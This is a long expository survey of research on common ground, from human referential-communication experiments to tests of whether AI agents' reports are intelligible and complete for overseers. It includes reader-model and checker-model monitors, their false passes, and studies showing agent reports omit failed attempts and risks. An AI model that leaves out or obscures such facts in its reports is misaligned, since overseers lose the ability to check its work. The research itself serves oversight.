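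Much of the remaining evidence comes from listeners, whose eye movements researchers can track moment to moment. In an experiment that Keysar and colleagues published in 2000, a director asked a listener to move objects around a set of shelves. The listener could see a few objects that they knew were hidden from the director. When the director asked for "the small candle" and the smallest candle was hidden, listeners often looked at it first and sometimes reached for it, although the director could not have meant it.

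Hanna, Tanenhaus and John Trueswell (2003) used a similar method and drew a different conclusion. When an instruction could apply either to an object both people knew about or to an identical one that only the listener knew about, the second object distracted listeners, but they were more likely to look at the shared one from their earliest looks onward. In a second experiment, the speaker sometimes had wrong information about the objects, and listeners used this mistaken view to quickly find the object the speaker meant. Charles Metzing and Brennan, also in 2003, had a speaker and a listener settle on a name for an object. Listeners took longer to find the object if the same speaker then used a new name for no reason, but not if a newcomer used the new name, so they must have kept track of who had agreed to what.

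In *Unconfounding Common Ground* (1997), Keysar argued that researchers often credit common ground with effects that a simpler theory, such as habit in reusing names, can explain. By his standard, an experiment that tests for an effect of common ground must keep the information the same and vary only whether both people share it. Some psychologists go further and attribute most of the findings to ordinary memory. On this view, seeing a particular partner reminds a speaker of the words associated with that partner, without any separate calculation of what the partner knows.

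The two camps' findings are easier to reconcile than their theories, because in both sides' experiments people are sensitive to what their partner knows, and private information interferes with this sensitivity. Speakers also have to look at the evidence they have about the listener. In *Let's you do that* (2007), instructors guided someone along a route and could see a simulated display of where that person was looking. They habitually began to correct the person without checking the display, relied on vague spoken replies instead, and checked even less under time pressure.

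Agent designers would use somewhat different remedies under the two theories. If writers adjust for the reader late, giving them time to reread and revise should help. Making the reader's knowledge more prominent while the writer is choosing words should help if many constraints compete from the start.

### Language models in conversation

Research on language models began with what they leave out of conversations. In 2024, Omar Shaikh and colleagues had models write some of the turns in recorded human dialogues and counted grounding acts, which include clarifying questions, acknowledgements and follow-up questions. Models produced far fewer than people did, and training on human preferences for responses widened the gap. Those models are now old, but the finding is still useful as history because it suggested that training could teach models to presume common ground instead of checking it.

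A 2025 study by Shaikh and others examined logs of real conversations with chatbots, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Models were a third as likely as people to ask for clarification and a sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request. The study also found that failures to establish common ground early in a conversation predicted poor performance later, a result that Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) highlight in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*.

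Models also tend not to ask for clarification when they read an unclear reference. In *It Depends*, Ellinger and Groh (2025) told models about, for example, a helicopter, an owl and a drum, then asked, "Why can it fly?" Both the helicopter and the owl fit. A response counted as correct if it asked which one the user meant, hedged, or covered both. In English, GPT-4o did this 81% of the time, but GPT-4o mini stayed below 13% in every language. When the prompt also requested simple language, almost every response was a confident answer, and the best model's average across languages fell to 38%. These models are also old, but the result suggests that an overseer that is itself a model may settle on one reading of "the second run" and carry on.

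### Reference games with models

In a reference game, two partners talk to identify pictures or objects for each other. Researchers have used these games to test whether vision-language models, which take images as well as text, develop shared names as people do.

In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model play a game in pairs. Each player saw three similar photographs and had to work out which ones the partner also had. A pair could score up to 18 points over three rounds.

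| Players | Average score | Words | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| Two copies of GPT-4o mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| Two copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |

People exchanged many short messages and used fewer words in total than the models, which wrote long descriptions and gave their partners few chances to respond. Even GPT-4.1's respectable score is partly misleading, because the model tended to copy its partner's answers, which raised its score when the right answers happened to match. A revised prompt that warned against common mistakes made the models behave more like people.

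Experiments that only pair models with each other can't show whether a person would understand, so Zeng and colleagues tested every combination of people and GPT-5.2 in a close copy of the card-matching task. The director described 12 baskets, the matcher put them in order, and each pair played four rounds. Both could send as many messages as they liked, and the model always had the full conversation history. The table shows the average change from one round to the next.

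| Director and matcher | Pairs | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Change in words used to describe baskets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 32 | +4.0 | −36.6 |
| Person and model | 22 | −1.1 | −32.0 |
| Model and person | 17 | −15.3 | −37.3 |
| Model and model | 18 | −5.3 | −1.8 |

The figures of −1.1 and −1.8 could be due to chance. The third row is the most relevant to agents' reports, because a model writes the description and a person has to understand it. When GPT-5.2 was the director, its pairs shortened their descriptions about as quickly as two people did, but their accuracy fell steeply. As the game went on, the descriptions also shared less wording with those from the previous round. People who shorten a description usually keep the part their partner has accepted, so the partner can connect "the ice skater" to the longer version. A short description in new words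 loses that connection, which may be why the human matchers did worse.

Zeng and colleagues turned off the model's reasoning so that it would respond quickly, and they asked it for concise messages. Both choices limit what the experiment can show about current agents. The model may have followed the instruction to be brief without the skill to do so safely.

Another 2026 study, by Jones and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. As Zeng and colleagues describe it, pairs of people and pairs of models each became more accurate and more consistent in their wording over 50 rounds, while pairs of one person and one model did poorly. Asking the model for shorter and more humanlike descriptions did not help. A person may therefore not understand names that work between two models.

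Models also struggle as outsiders to a conversation. Wang and colleagues gave seven models transcripts of people playing the card-matching game and asked the models to match the cards. The best large models got between about 46% and 77% right, depending on the pictures and the round, and none improved consistently as they read more rounds from the same pair. The people in the transcripts had all matched every card.

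The models in most of these games tended to describe too much, whereas the agents that write "R07" explain too little. This is probably because a basket in a reference game has no name when the game begins, while an agent that has worked for hours already has short names to use. Reference games therefore test whether models build shared names with a partner, but not what models do with private names they already have.

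### Models that know what their reader does not

A closer test is to give a model some information and ask it to act as though it didn't have it. Christian and Mazor (2026) did this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They adapted 65 scenarios from a dataset by Tamkin and colleagues, each requiring a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve their loan. Each scenario had eight versions that differed only in the person's race and gender, and a ninth that mentioned neither.

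The researchers could give the same model versions with and without race and gender, so they knew exactly what it would have decided without that information. They measured how strongly the model favored "yes" over "no" on a logarithmic scale, and how far this shifted from its answer to the version without race and gender. A shift of 0 would mean that the model answered as if it had never been given the information.

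| What the researchers asked the model to do | Distance for Qwen2.5-7B | Distance for GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide, with no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if it did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Use a rewritten scenario without them, and imagine it had never seen the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from those the model would have given if it had really lacked the information. Yet the first three instructions partly reduced the systematic preference for some groups, and after the rewriting Christian and Mazor could no longer detect one. But the models were poor at predicting their own uninformed answers. Some of the added distance may come from the instructions themselves, since changing a prompt can make a model more likely to answer yes whatever the scenario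 contains.

Removing the information worked. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool that sent a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model, which could not see the conversation. If the prompt leaves out a person's race, the copy cannot take it into account. But when told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used the tool only 24% of the time and Qwen only 30%.

The models sometimes sent these copies the edited scenario without the question, as though the copy had already been given the conversation and the task. The copy was identical to the writer except that it lacked this context. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but a third of its messages under the "ignore" instruction revealed the gender through a pronoun.

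Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) directly tested writing for a less informed reader in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*. In the experiment, a robot has broken down and needs a person's help. The writer, a person or a language model, knows the robot's parts and the building, and sends one request. The reader must then complete the task in a computer game without asking questions. Readers called "experts" get the same labels or instructions as the writer, while "novices" do not.

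One of the four tasks closely resembles the problem of coined labels. The reader must connect two robot parts with invented names such as "Vornak" and "Torvin". Experts see the names on the parts, but novices do not. A novice cannot learn which part is the Vornak by exploring, so the request has to describe it by its shape, color or position.

| Who wrote the requests | Experts who succeeded | Novices who succeeded | Difference, percentage points |
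|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.2% | 47.9% | 28.3 |
| Language models | 73.9% | 57.5% | 16.4 |

Although the human writers had been warned which information their readers might lack, more than half of the novices' attempts failed. In the task with invented names, novices did better when requests gave both the name and a visible description than when they gave only the name. But writers chose their own wording, so those who added descriptions may also have written clearer requests in other ways.

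The models did better with novices than people did in all four tasks. This is some evidence, though not strong, against the claim that language models are worse than people at writing for someone who knows less. Ekpo and colleagues ran the two studies separately and used only 24 requests from models. The models also received only a short description of the situation and had not spent hours using "Vornak" in their own notes.

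### How far the human diagnosis carries over

The human experiments offer several explanations for an unexplained label, and researchers have tested them to very different degrees in models.

Private knowledge may influence a writer even when they try to set it aside. This can happen in a language model because it can draw on its whole context for every word it writes. That context includes both what the overseer has seen and what they haven't, and the model needs to have learned to treat the two differently. Christian and Mazor tested whether instructions can remove the influence of part of the context and found that the instructions could not fully remove it. However, their models made one-word decisions, and a model that can't predict what it would decide without certain information might still manage to define a name for a reader. The nearest evidence on agents' reports is Jiang and colleagues'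 finding that a notice about what the reader had seen made almost no difference.

A developer can give a fresh copy of the model only the overseer's messages and the draft, so that it reads the draft without the agent's working context. This remedy has no human counterpart, because a person cannot forget what a label like K stands for before rereading a message.

Lack of feedback is another possible explanation. An agent writing a report doesn't see the puzzled look a person would get for saying "the Vornak." If this were the main problem, models should do well when their readers can reply. Zeng and colleagues let human matchers reply, but accuracy still fell from round to round when GPT-5.2 without reasoning was the director, so feedback alone was not enough for that model. They did not compare the same model with and without replies, so their results don't show how much feedback helps.

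An agent may also use a label because the label has appeared many times earlier in its context. Familiarity can similarly make people think knowledge is more common. In a 2017 study, Birch and colleagues found that students who had already seen a set of questions, without the answers, estimated that more of their peers would know the answers than students new to the questions did. A language model can reuse a label without having any opinion about its reader, since models readily repeat expressions from their context.

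None of the experiments described here isolates this explanation, but Keysar's standard suggests how one could. Two agents would get the same working context, containing the label the same number of times, but only one agent's overseer would have read an explanation of the label. If both agents used the label without explaining it equally often, the overseer's knowledge would not be affecting their choice. A second comparison would hold the overseer's knowledge fixed and vary how often the label appears in the context. If this changed how often the agents left the label unexplained, it would suggest that repetition influences the choice.

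An agent might still adjust its report for its reader after drafting it. Horton and Keysar's speakers took account of their listeners when they had time, and an agent that has finished its task could in principle reread its report with no time limit. The experiments with models provide little evidence about whether this would work, because the models had about as little chance to revise as a speaker under time pressure. Zeng and colleagues switched reasoning off, and Christian and Mazor measured the first word of an immediate answer.

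## Tests of whether a reader can interpret an agent's report

Jiang and colleagues studied the case that reference games and invented robot parts only approximate, in which an agent finishes a long task and writes to someone who saw none of it. They collected 480 reports and had a language model read each one from the requester's position and list what it could not interpret. They adapted their method from research on the simpler problem of what a sentence loses when it is taken out of its document.

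### Sentences that stand alone

A search engine might answer a question about Croatia's football team with a sentence that begins "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". Someone reading the Wikipedia article it comes from already knows that "their" refers to the team and that the competition is the World Cup, but someone reading it on a page of search results may know neither.

Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, formally defined the task of repairing such sentences. Take a sentence s and its context c, which is the text before it. A new sentence s′ is a valid decontextualization of s if it meets two conditions:

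- A reader can interpret s′ in the empty context, with nothing before it.
- On its own, s′ is true in exactly the same circumstances as s was in context c.

In the example, a valid s′ replaces "their" with "the Croatia national football team's" and adds "in the FIFA World Cup". If the original sentence is a reply to someone who asks whether Croatia has ever won, it implies that Croatia has not. The definition doesn't require s′ to preserve implications like this.

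Whether someone can interpret a sentence without context depends on what they know, and Choi and colleagues left this to the judgement of the people rewriting the sentences. One of them explained that the American Baking Competition is a reality television series, and another did not. Explanations also make a sentence longer. When raters compared answers to search questions, they preferred the rewritten sentence 730 times and the original 426 times, but they tended to prefer the original when the added words were irrelevant to the question. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) therefore sets a second goal for statements that a program will fact-check, which is to include only as much extra information as they need to stand alone.

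Technical writing is much harder to make understandable out of context. In *A Question Answering Framework for Decontextualizing User-facing Snippets from Scientific Documents*, Newman, Soldaini and colleagues (2023) asked five computer scientists to rewrite passages from Wikipedia and from research papers so that they made sense on their own. They spent about a minute and a half on average on a Wikipedia sentence and about five minutes on a passage from a paper. Four of the five found explanations of unfamiliar terms that contained other unfamiliar terms. An agent can create the same problem by explaining one run in terms of another that the reader has never heard of.

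Newman and colleagues divided the work into three steps: write down the questions a reader would have, answer them from the paper, and rewrite the passage using the answers. Two of the computer scientists first tried without writing questions. Both left abbreviations or references unexplained and said they had lost track of what needed explaining. They stopped making these mistakes once they wrote questions first. The language models of 2023 could rewrite a passage fairly well if people supplied the questions and answers, but they were poor at finding the answers and often asked the wrong questions. Some questions were wrong only for certain readers. Most people might reasonably ask "What is ROUGE score?", but someone who works on automatic summaries would not, because ROUGE is a standard measure in that field.

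Jiang and colleagues keep the questions and answers but replace the definition's empty context with the reader's context, which is everything the requester has seen. An agent can therefore use names it explained in earlier reports, which the original definition would not allow.

### How the reader model works

A reader model is a language model that receives only the reader's context and the report, so that its difficulties show what a person in that position could not understand. Jiang and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. Their prompt tells it that it wrote the requests, that it has a professional background in the field and knows the common terms, and that it has not seen the agent's work. The test then has four steps:

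1. The model lists the questions it would need answered before it could understand the report. Each question must copy the words it is about, and must concern a definition, a reference or missing background. The prompt rules out questions that merely ask for more detail.
2. The software adds a question about every identifier that appears in the report and in the agent's private material but nowhere in the reader's context. It removes questions about file names and paths, on the assumption that the requester can open the files.
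3. The model looks for the answer to each question near the words in question, then in the rest of the report, then in the reader's context. It may not use its own knowledge, and it must copy out a passage that supports the answer.
4. Any question without such a passage counts as an information gap.

A report fails if it has any information gap, is in the wrong language, or omits anything the requester asked for.

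The rule about copying a passage is there because a capable model can often guess what an unclear term means. If a report about an online shop contained the phrase "K wiped", the model might well suggest that K stood for some kind of customer data. The requester would still not know what K meant, and the model's guess would hide that.

The shop owner's whole report reads, "Cause was F2. Applied B-long from the notes. S1 to S4 pass, K wiped." If the owner had seen only their own request, the test should find gaps at F2, B-long, S1 to S4 and K. The model might still accept "Cause was F2" as the answer to the owner's question, and the report would then fail only because of its gaps. If an earlier report had defined K as the saved baskets, the model could quote that definition and K would no longer be a gap.

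The exemption for file names is generous to the agent, because the test does not check whether the requester can reach the files.

### Agreement between the reader model and people

Five researchers from different fields labeled 300 reports to check the reader model. They read each collaboration from the beginning, saw only what the requester would have seen, and read each report once at their normal pace. They then chose one of three labels: readable as it stood, readable after someone added information, or beyond repair or not an answer to the question. Jiang and colleagues counted the last two labels as failures and used the majority's verdict.

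| | Reader model failed it | Reader model passed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most annotators failed it | 171 | 20 | 191 |
| Most annotators passed it | 34 | 75 | 109 |
| Total | 205 | 95 | 300 |

The model agreed with the majority on 246 reports, or 82%. Some of that agreement is luck, since two raters who failed reports at random, but at these overall rates, would agree about 55% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement rises from this level toward 100%:

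**κ = (0.82 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.60**

When Jiang and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority of the other four, kappa ranged from 0.57 to 0.68. The model therefore agrees with people about as well as a human annotator does, though at the low end of that range.

The model errs more often by failing a readable report than by passing an unreadable one. It failed 31% of the reports that most annotators passed, and passed about 10% of those that most annotators failed. It even failed 19% of the 57 reports that all five annotators passed, so an agent whose reports were all clear to people might still have a measured failure rate of around one in five.

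The number of gaps is a good guide to whether people had trouble.

| Gaps the reader model found | Reports | Share that most annotators failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 26% |
| One | 75 | 71% |
| Two or more | 117 | 94% |

The 26% in the first row includes reports that failed for some reason other than a gap, such as not answering the question. The reader model failed 13 of the 108 reports in that row for such reasons. Most annotators also failed 20 of the 95 reports it passed. A pass from the reader model is therefore decent evidence, but not a guarantee, that a person can follow the report.

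The model is less reliable at identifying which words cause the trouble. About a third of the gaps it flagged were on words no annotator had marked, and it found only 61% of the passages marked by a majority of annotators. Someone who used its questions as a list of corrections would make some unnecessary changes and miss some needed ones.

Annotators also took longer over the reports that most of them failed, with a median of 85 seconds compared with 50.

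### How often reports failed

Eight models from seven families each worked on four projects: finding mislabeled examples in a dataset, answering questions about long documents, changing the price of a subscription, and redesigning how new users start with a software product. Two projects were in English and two in Chinese. In each project, the agent received 15 scripted messages over three sessions and wrote a report after each one. It could search a small library and run simulated studies or designs. Its standing instructions did not mention who would read its reports.

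Of the 480 reports, 258 (54%) failed. In the table, a tool-calling turn is one message from the agent that contains at least one tool call.

| Model | Reports that failed | Reports with an information gap | Failed after three or more tool-calling turns | Median turns before a report | Median length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 82% | 78% | 89% | 5 | 2,645 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65% | 63% | 71% | 4 | 2,136 |
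| MiniMax M3 | 53% | 37% | 62% | 1 | 2,232 |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | 42% | 68% | 2 | 1,710 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 43% | 76% | 1 | 2,169 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 50% | 42% | 50% | 1 | 1,672 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48% | 45% | 63% | 1 | 2,394 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 20% | 54% | 1 | 2,552 |

The six models in the middle are too close to rank confidently with only 60 reports from each. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol clearly differ, and length does not explain the difference, because their reports were almost equally long.

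The amount of work an agent does may partly explain the failures. Across all models, 70% of reports failed after three or more tool-calling turns, compared with 40% after one or two. This fits the prediction that reports become harder to follow as the agent does more that the reader has not seen. But 48% of reports failed when the agent had called no tools since the requester's last message. These reports can still use names from earlier work, and some models had trouble however much work they had done. Without any tool calls, 67% of Claude Opus 5's reports failed, compared with 20% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The models that used the most tools also wrote the least intelligible reports, so differences between models may account for some of the overall pattern. Within individual models, six of eight had more failures after three or more turns than after no tool calls, as a share of reports.

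The 54% figure comes from projects where the requester was a script that sent its next message regardless of what the agent had just written. A person would often have asked what a name meant, and would then have known the answer when reading later reports. But Jiang and colleagues' reader knows the field, and a manager who delegated the same work without a background in statistics would probably find more gaps. The rate also varied between projects, from 41% for the subscription price to 66% for the mislabeled examples, so four projects are too few to estimate how often agents' reports fail in general.

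### What the reader was missing

Most failed reports had at least one information gap, and many failed in several ways at once.

| Kind of failure | Share of the 258 failed reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer to material the requester had not seen | 46% | "R03", an entry in the literature index |
| Coined label | 42% | "crn_hierbm25_L" |
| Established term without an explanation | 24% | "CUPED adjustment", a method for analyzing A/B tests |
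| Missing background | 2% | A comparison of two scores that does not give the sample size |
| Request not answered | 28% | A list of changes, without the result the requester wanted |
| Wrong language | 7% | A report in English to someone who wrote in Chinese |

The first four rows are kinds of information gap. A language model sorted the gaps, and its labels matched those of two annotators about as well as the annotators' labels matched each other.

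These gaps do not cost the reader equally, since a reader can look up CUPED, like HyDE, but not crn_hierbm25_L.

The share of pointers probably depends on the tools in the experiment. If the literature index had not used short codes like R03, the agent would have been more likely to refer to papers by author or title, which the requester could have looked up.

Reports with gaps had 2.1 of them on average. In 58% of these reports, the first gap came in the first third of the text. That is not far above the roughly half expected if gaps fell at random, since so many reports had several. Jiang and colleagues point out that a gap this early stops the requester before they reach most of the content.

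More than half of the 198 coined labels in the failed reports came from the agents' own notes and tool calls. These include the 23% that came from project memory, which the agent had saved in an earlier session.

Yet an agent can do this work without passing on its labels. None of GPT-5.6 Sol's 18 failed reports contained a label it had coined, though nearly half left an established term unexplained and seven did not answer the request. Coined labels appeared in 31% of MiniMax M3's failed reports and 27% of Qwen3.6 Plus's. The difference seems to lie in how the models write rather than in how much work they did, since all three usually made only one tool-calling turn before a report and never filled their context enough to need compaction.

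### Instructions and separate writing passes

To find out what reduces the failures, Jiang and colleagues returned to 256 points where an agent had written a report. They kept the work up to each point fixed and had the same model write the report again under six conditions.

The agent kept its working context in three conditions. In the default condition, it received no instruction about the report. In the second, its standing instructions included a notice that the user had seen only their own messages and the agent's earlier reports. In the "requirements" condition, this notice came instead in a message just before the report, which also told the agent to answer the user's latest message first, then report what it had done, the result, the next step and where to check the evidence, and to define any name the user had not seen.

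In the other three conditions, the model worked in a new conversation and received everything the requester had seen, plus either the full record of the work or a list of results the agent had extracted from it. In one of these conditions, the model also received the requirements.

| Where the model wrote | What it received | Failure rate | Reduction, percentage points (95% interval) | Errors and omissions per report |
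|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working context | No instruction | 52% | – | 1.41 |
| Working context | Notice | 50% | 2.7 (−5.2 to 11.2) | 1.34 |
| Working context | Requirements | 43% | 9.8 (3.0 to 16.8) | 1.07 |
| New conversation | Full record | 47% | 5.1 (−0.4 to 10.9) | 1.37 |
| New conversation | List of results | 49% | 3.1 (−2.0 to 8.1) | 1.45 |
| New conversation | Full record and requirements | 42% | 10.2 (2.3 to 18.1) | 1.16 |

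An interval that includes zero means the change could be due to chance, so only the two conditions with the requirements produced a clear improvement. With the requirements in place, starting a new conversation made almost no further difference.

The last column is a check on whether reports became easier to read by becoming less accurate. A checker model compared each report with the record and counted false or unsupported statements and missing key results. Both became less common under the requirements. The checker is the same Gemini model as the reader, and Jiang and colleagues do not describe comparing its counts with human counts, so these figures deserve less confidence than the failure rates.

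Developers already use instructions of this kind. Like Jiang and colleagues' requirements, the instruction Anthropic suggests for Claude Fable 5's final messages calls for the outcome first, but it also covers length. The agent should keep a report short by leaving out details that don't affect what the reader does next, not by compressing its sentences, and should choose clarity over brevity if it can't have both. Anthropic does not give failure rates with and without the instruction.

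Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* says the later model uses little unexplained jargon, though its prose is sometimes denser, with longer sentences. If so, the rate for Claude Opus 5 may not apply to it. The guide still suggests asking the model to end with a recap that a person can understand without reading the earlier messages.

### Rewriting by a second model

A second model can also improve the report after the agent has written it. Jiang and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the request, the record of the work and the default report, and asked it to rewrite the report once under the same requirements, using only facts from the record. The failure rate fell from 52% to 36%, the largest reduction in the study, and errors and omissions fell from 1.41 to 1.13 per report.

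Many of the changes were small. For example, Claude Opus 5's phrase "read_file truncates at ~8k characters" was changed to say that the file-viewing tool cuts off long files at about that length.

| Family | Default | Notice | Requirements | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 72% | 84% | 53% | 47% |
| GLM | 59% | 59% | 47% | 59% |
| DeepSeek (two models) | 56% | 44% | 44% | 38% |
| Kimi | 56% | 41% | 47% | 38% |
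| MiniMax | 53% | 53% | 59% | 28% |
| Qwen | 41% | 56% | 25% | 25% |
| GPT | 25% | 16% | 22% | 13% |

Each figure is based on 32 reports, or 64 for DeepSeek, so some of the differences, such as the higher rates for Claude and Qwen under the notice, are probably due to chance. Even so, the same rewriting model produced reports that failed 13% of the time when working from GPT-5.6 Sol's drafts and 59% of the time when working from GLM-5.3's, so a rewriter does not fix every problem in the original work and draft.

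A language model had scored all of these reports, so the rewriter may have learned to write reports that work for a model but not for people. Jiang and colleagues tested this with five annotators, who read either the default report or its rewrite at 83 points without being told that there were two versions. On average, 52% of the annotators who saw a default report failed it, compared with 32% of those who saw the rewrite. The reader model's failure rate on the same reports fell slightly less, from 51% to 37%. The annotators' results are the best evidence in the study that any of the remedies helps people. The study did not test the requirements alone with human readers.

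Rewriting requires an extra call to a model, which has to read the record of the work. The rewriter may also remove a name that the requester will need later, although the instruction to define unseen names allows it to keep the name and add a description.

### Choosing among several drafts

Models sometimes write an intelligible report and sometimes an unintelligible one from the same context. To measure this, Jiang and colleagues had a smaller agent model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, write 16 reports at each of 100 points, both by default and in a new conversation with the requirements. They counted a report as usable only if the reader model accepted it twice.

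| Reports drawn at each point | Points with a usable report, default | Points with a usable report, with requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 52% |
| 4 | 65% | 84% |
| 16 | 81% | 97% |

If every context were equally hard to report on, four draws at a 52% success rate would give at least one usable report about 95% of the time. The actual figure is 84%, so some contexts are harder to report on than others.

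Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model can write a usable report for almost every context. The 97% figure probably overstates this, because sampling more reports also gives the reader model more chances to accept a bad one by mistake. In the validation, the reader model passed about 10% of the reports that most annotators failed. If its mistakes were independent, it would accept at least one of 16 bad reports more than 80% of the time. Its mistakes on similar drafts are unlikely to be independent, and requiring two acceptances removes some of them. But no annotators read the selected reports to check. The same problem would arise if a developer used the reader model as a training reward.

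### What the remedies suggest about the cause

Without the requirements, having the model write the report in a new conversation lowered the failure rate only from 52% to 47%, and the interval includes no change. In the new conversation, the model saw the requester's messages and the record of the work as separate labeled documents, so it didn't have to remember which was which. If the failures occurred simply because agents write reports at the end of a long session, when their context is full of their own work, the new conversation should have prevented many of them.

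The new conversation still contained many of the agent's labels because they were in the record. The list of results was shorter, but the agent had written that too, from inside its working context. These conditions therefore count against the idea that the agent merely confuses what it has seen with what the requester has seen, but a model may still tend to repeat whatever names it finds in its source material, however the material is arranged.

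The same model, after the same work, wrote a readable report more often when it was given requirements that described one, which suggests that part of the problem is what models do by default. But 43% of reports still failed, even though the agent had just read an instruction to define every name the user had not seen. The reader model probably failed some readable reports by mistake. In other cases, the agent may not have recognised that a name was new to the user, as the curse of knowledge would predict. Separating these explanations would require checking which kinds of gap remained under the requirements and whether people found them too.

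It is also unclear whether the requirements worked better than the notice and, if so, why. Their intervals overlap considerably, and the study reports no direct test of one against the other. The two texts differed in position as well as content. The notice was in the agent's standing instructions, which could be tens of thousands of tokens back by the time the agent wrote its report, while the requirements came immediately before it wrote. An agent might respond to the notice alone if it came just before the report, or ignore the requirements if it had read them three sessions earlier. Testing both texts in both positions would show whether agents need a description of a good report or only a timely reminder of who will read it.

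## Tests that compare a report with the work it describes

Jiang and colleagues' reader model has no access to the record of the work, so it cannot detect when a report omits a failed test or makes a clear but false statement. To find these faults, researchers compare reports with the record. Some ask how much of what happened a reader could learn from the report, and others check whether the agent did what the report describes.

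### Testing a summary with questions

Both approaches have precedents in research on automatic summaries. For years, the usual way to score a summary was to count the words it shared with one written by a person. In *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*, Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth (2020) argue that two summaries can share words without sharing information, and they propose QAEval, a measure based on question answering.

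In one example, a summary written by a person contains the sentence "Several churches in Baghdad have been attacked." A program picks out the phrases "several churches" and "Baghdad" and writes a question for each: "What has been attacked in Baghdad?" and "Where have several churches been attacked?" A second program tries to answer both questions from the summary being tested, and can mark either as unanswerable. The score is the share of questions answered correctly, so a summary that mentioned attacks on several churches but not the city would get about half the credit.

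QAEval needs a reference summary written by a person, which an overseer rarely has for an agent's work. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, do without one by comparing the summary directly with its source. To measure precision, a program writes questions about the summary, answers them from the source, and checks how well the two sets of answers agree. To measure recall, it writes questions about the source and tries to answer them from the summary:

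**recall = Σ (w × a) / Σ w**

Here w is the estimated importance of a question, and a is the probability that the summary contains an answer to it. Suppose the source yields three questions with weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the summary clearly answers the first and last. Its recall is 1.0 / 1.6, or about 0.63. The final score is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is low if either is low.

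On news summaries, precision correlated at 0.47 with people's ratings of factual consistency but only 0.22 with their ratings of relevance. Recall correlated at 0.31 with consistency and 0.38 with relevance. For an agent's report, precision corresponds to faithfulness and recall to completeness, so an overseer could not tell from a single combined score whether a poor report was false or only incomplete.

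The importance weights are harder to apply to agents' reports. Scialom and colleagues learned them from what news summaries usually include, and they point out that a buyer and a seller might look for different information in the same contract. Nobody has a large collection of model reports from which to learn what an overseer needs.

### How CTXGAP measures recoverability

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure the recall of coding agents' reports in a study they call CTXGAP. Their measure, recoverability, is the share of questions about the work that a reader can answer from the agent's reports alone.

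The agents worked on 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source Python projects with hidden tests that check each fix. In every task, the user gave the same four instructions: investigate without changing any code, implement a fix, run tests and report the result, and assess the remaining risk. The agent reported after each one. These points are the study's checkpoints, and at each of them Xu and colleagues did the following:

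1. A model read the record of the work and extracted facts about the state of the task, such as failures, decisions, risks and progress. It rated each fact's importance from 1 to 3, and the study dropped those rated 1.
2. The model wrote questions about a sample of the remaining facts, with a reference answer for each.
3. An observer, which was another copy of the model, answered the questions three times from the user's instructions and the agent's reports so far. It answered the same questions from other material, including everything in the agent's working context.
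4. A judge gave each answer 1 point if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly correct and 0 otherwise.

The questions covered some kinds of fact more fully than others, so the researchers weighted the scores. If a checkpoint had 40 facts about failures and the questions covered 10 of them, each of those questions counted four times.

The main result is the difference between the observer's two scores:

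**gap = share answered from the full context − share answered from the reports**

The observer is the same model in both cases, so the gap reflects what it was given to read. Comparing the two cases also accounts for questions that are hard to answer even with all the material. The researchers discarded 54 questions that the observer never answered even partly from the full context, and two that it could answer fully from the task description, which left 4,799.

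| What the observer read | Mean length, characters | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| The latest report only | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All the agent's reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything in the terminal display | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| The full context without the agent's reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| The full context | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The gap between the reports and the full context is 40.7 percentage points (95% interval 37.3 to 43.8). The whole terminal display closes about half of this gap, but it has almost four times as much text and still hides or shortens long outputs. Most of the remaining gap comes from tool calls and their results, since the agent's private reasoning adds only 3.7 points.

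Xu and colleagues also copied the agent's session at each checkpoint and asked the agent the questions directly. It answered 93.6% correctly, so it still had the information missing from its reports. An overseer could get most of this information by asking, but has no reason to ask about a failed attempt they don't know about.

The gap remained in the 30 of 37 tasks where hidden tests confirmed that the agent had solved the problem. At the last checkpoint of those tasks, the observer answered 57.1% of questions from the reports and 91.9% from the full context, a gap of 34.8 points. The agent was explicitly asked about remaining risk in the last instruction, so these reports probably disclose more than an agent would volunteer.

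### Facts that a report mentions too briefly

A report can score low on recoverability because it is unintelligible or because it is incomplete. If the question is "What happened to the customers' saved baskets?", a report that describes the deletion as "K wiped" and one that leaves it out would both score zero.

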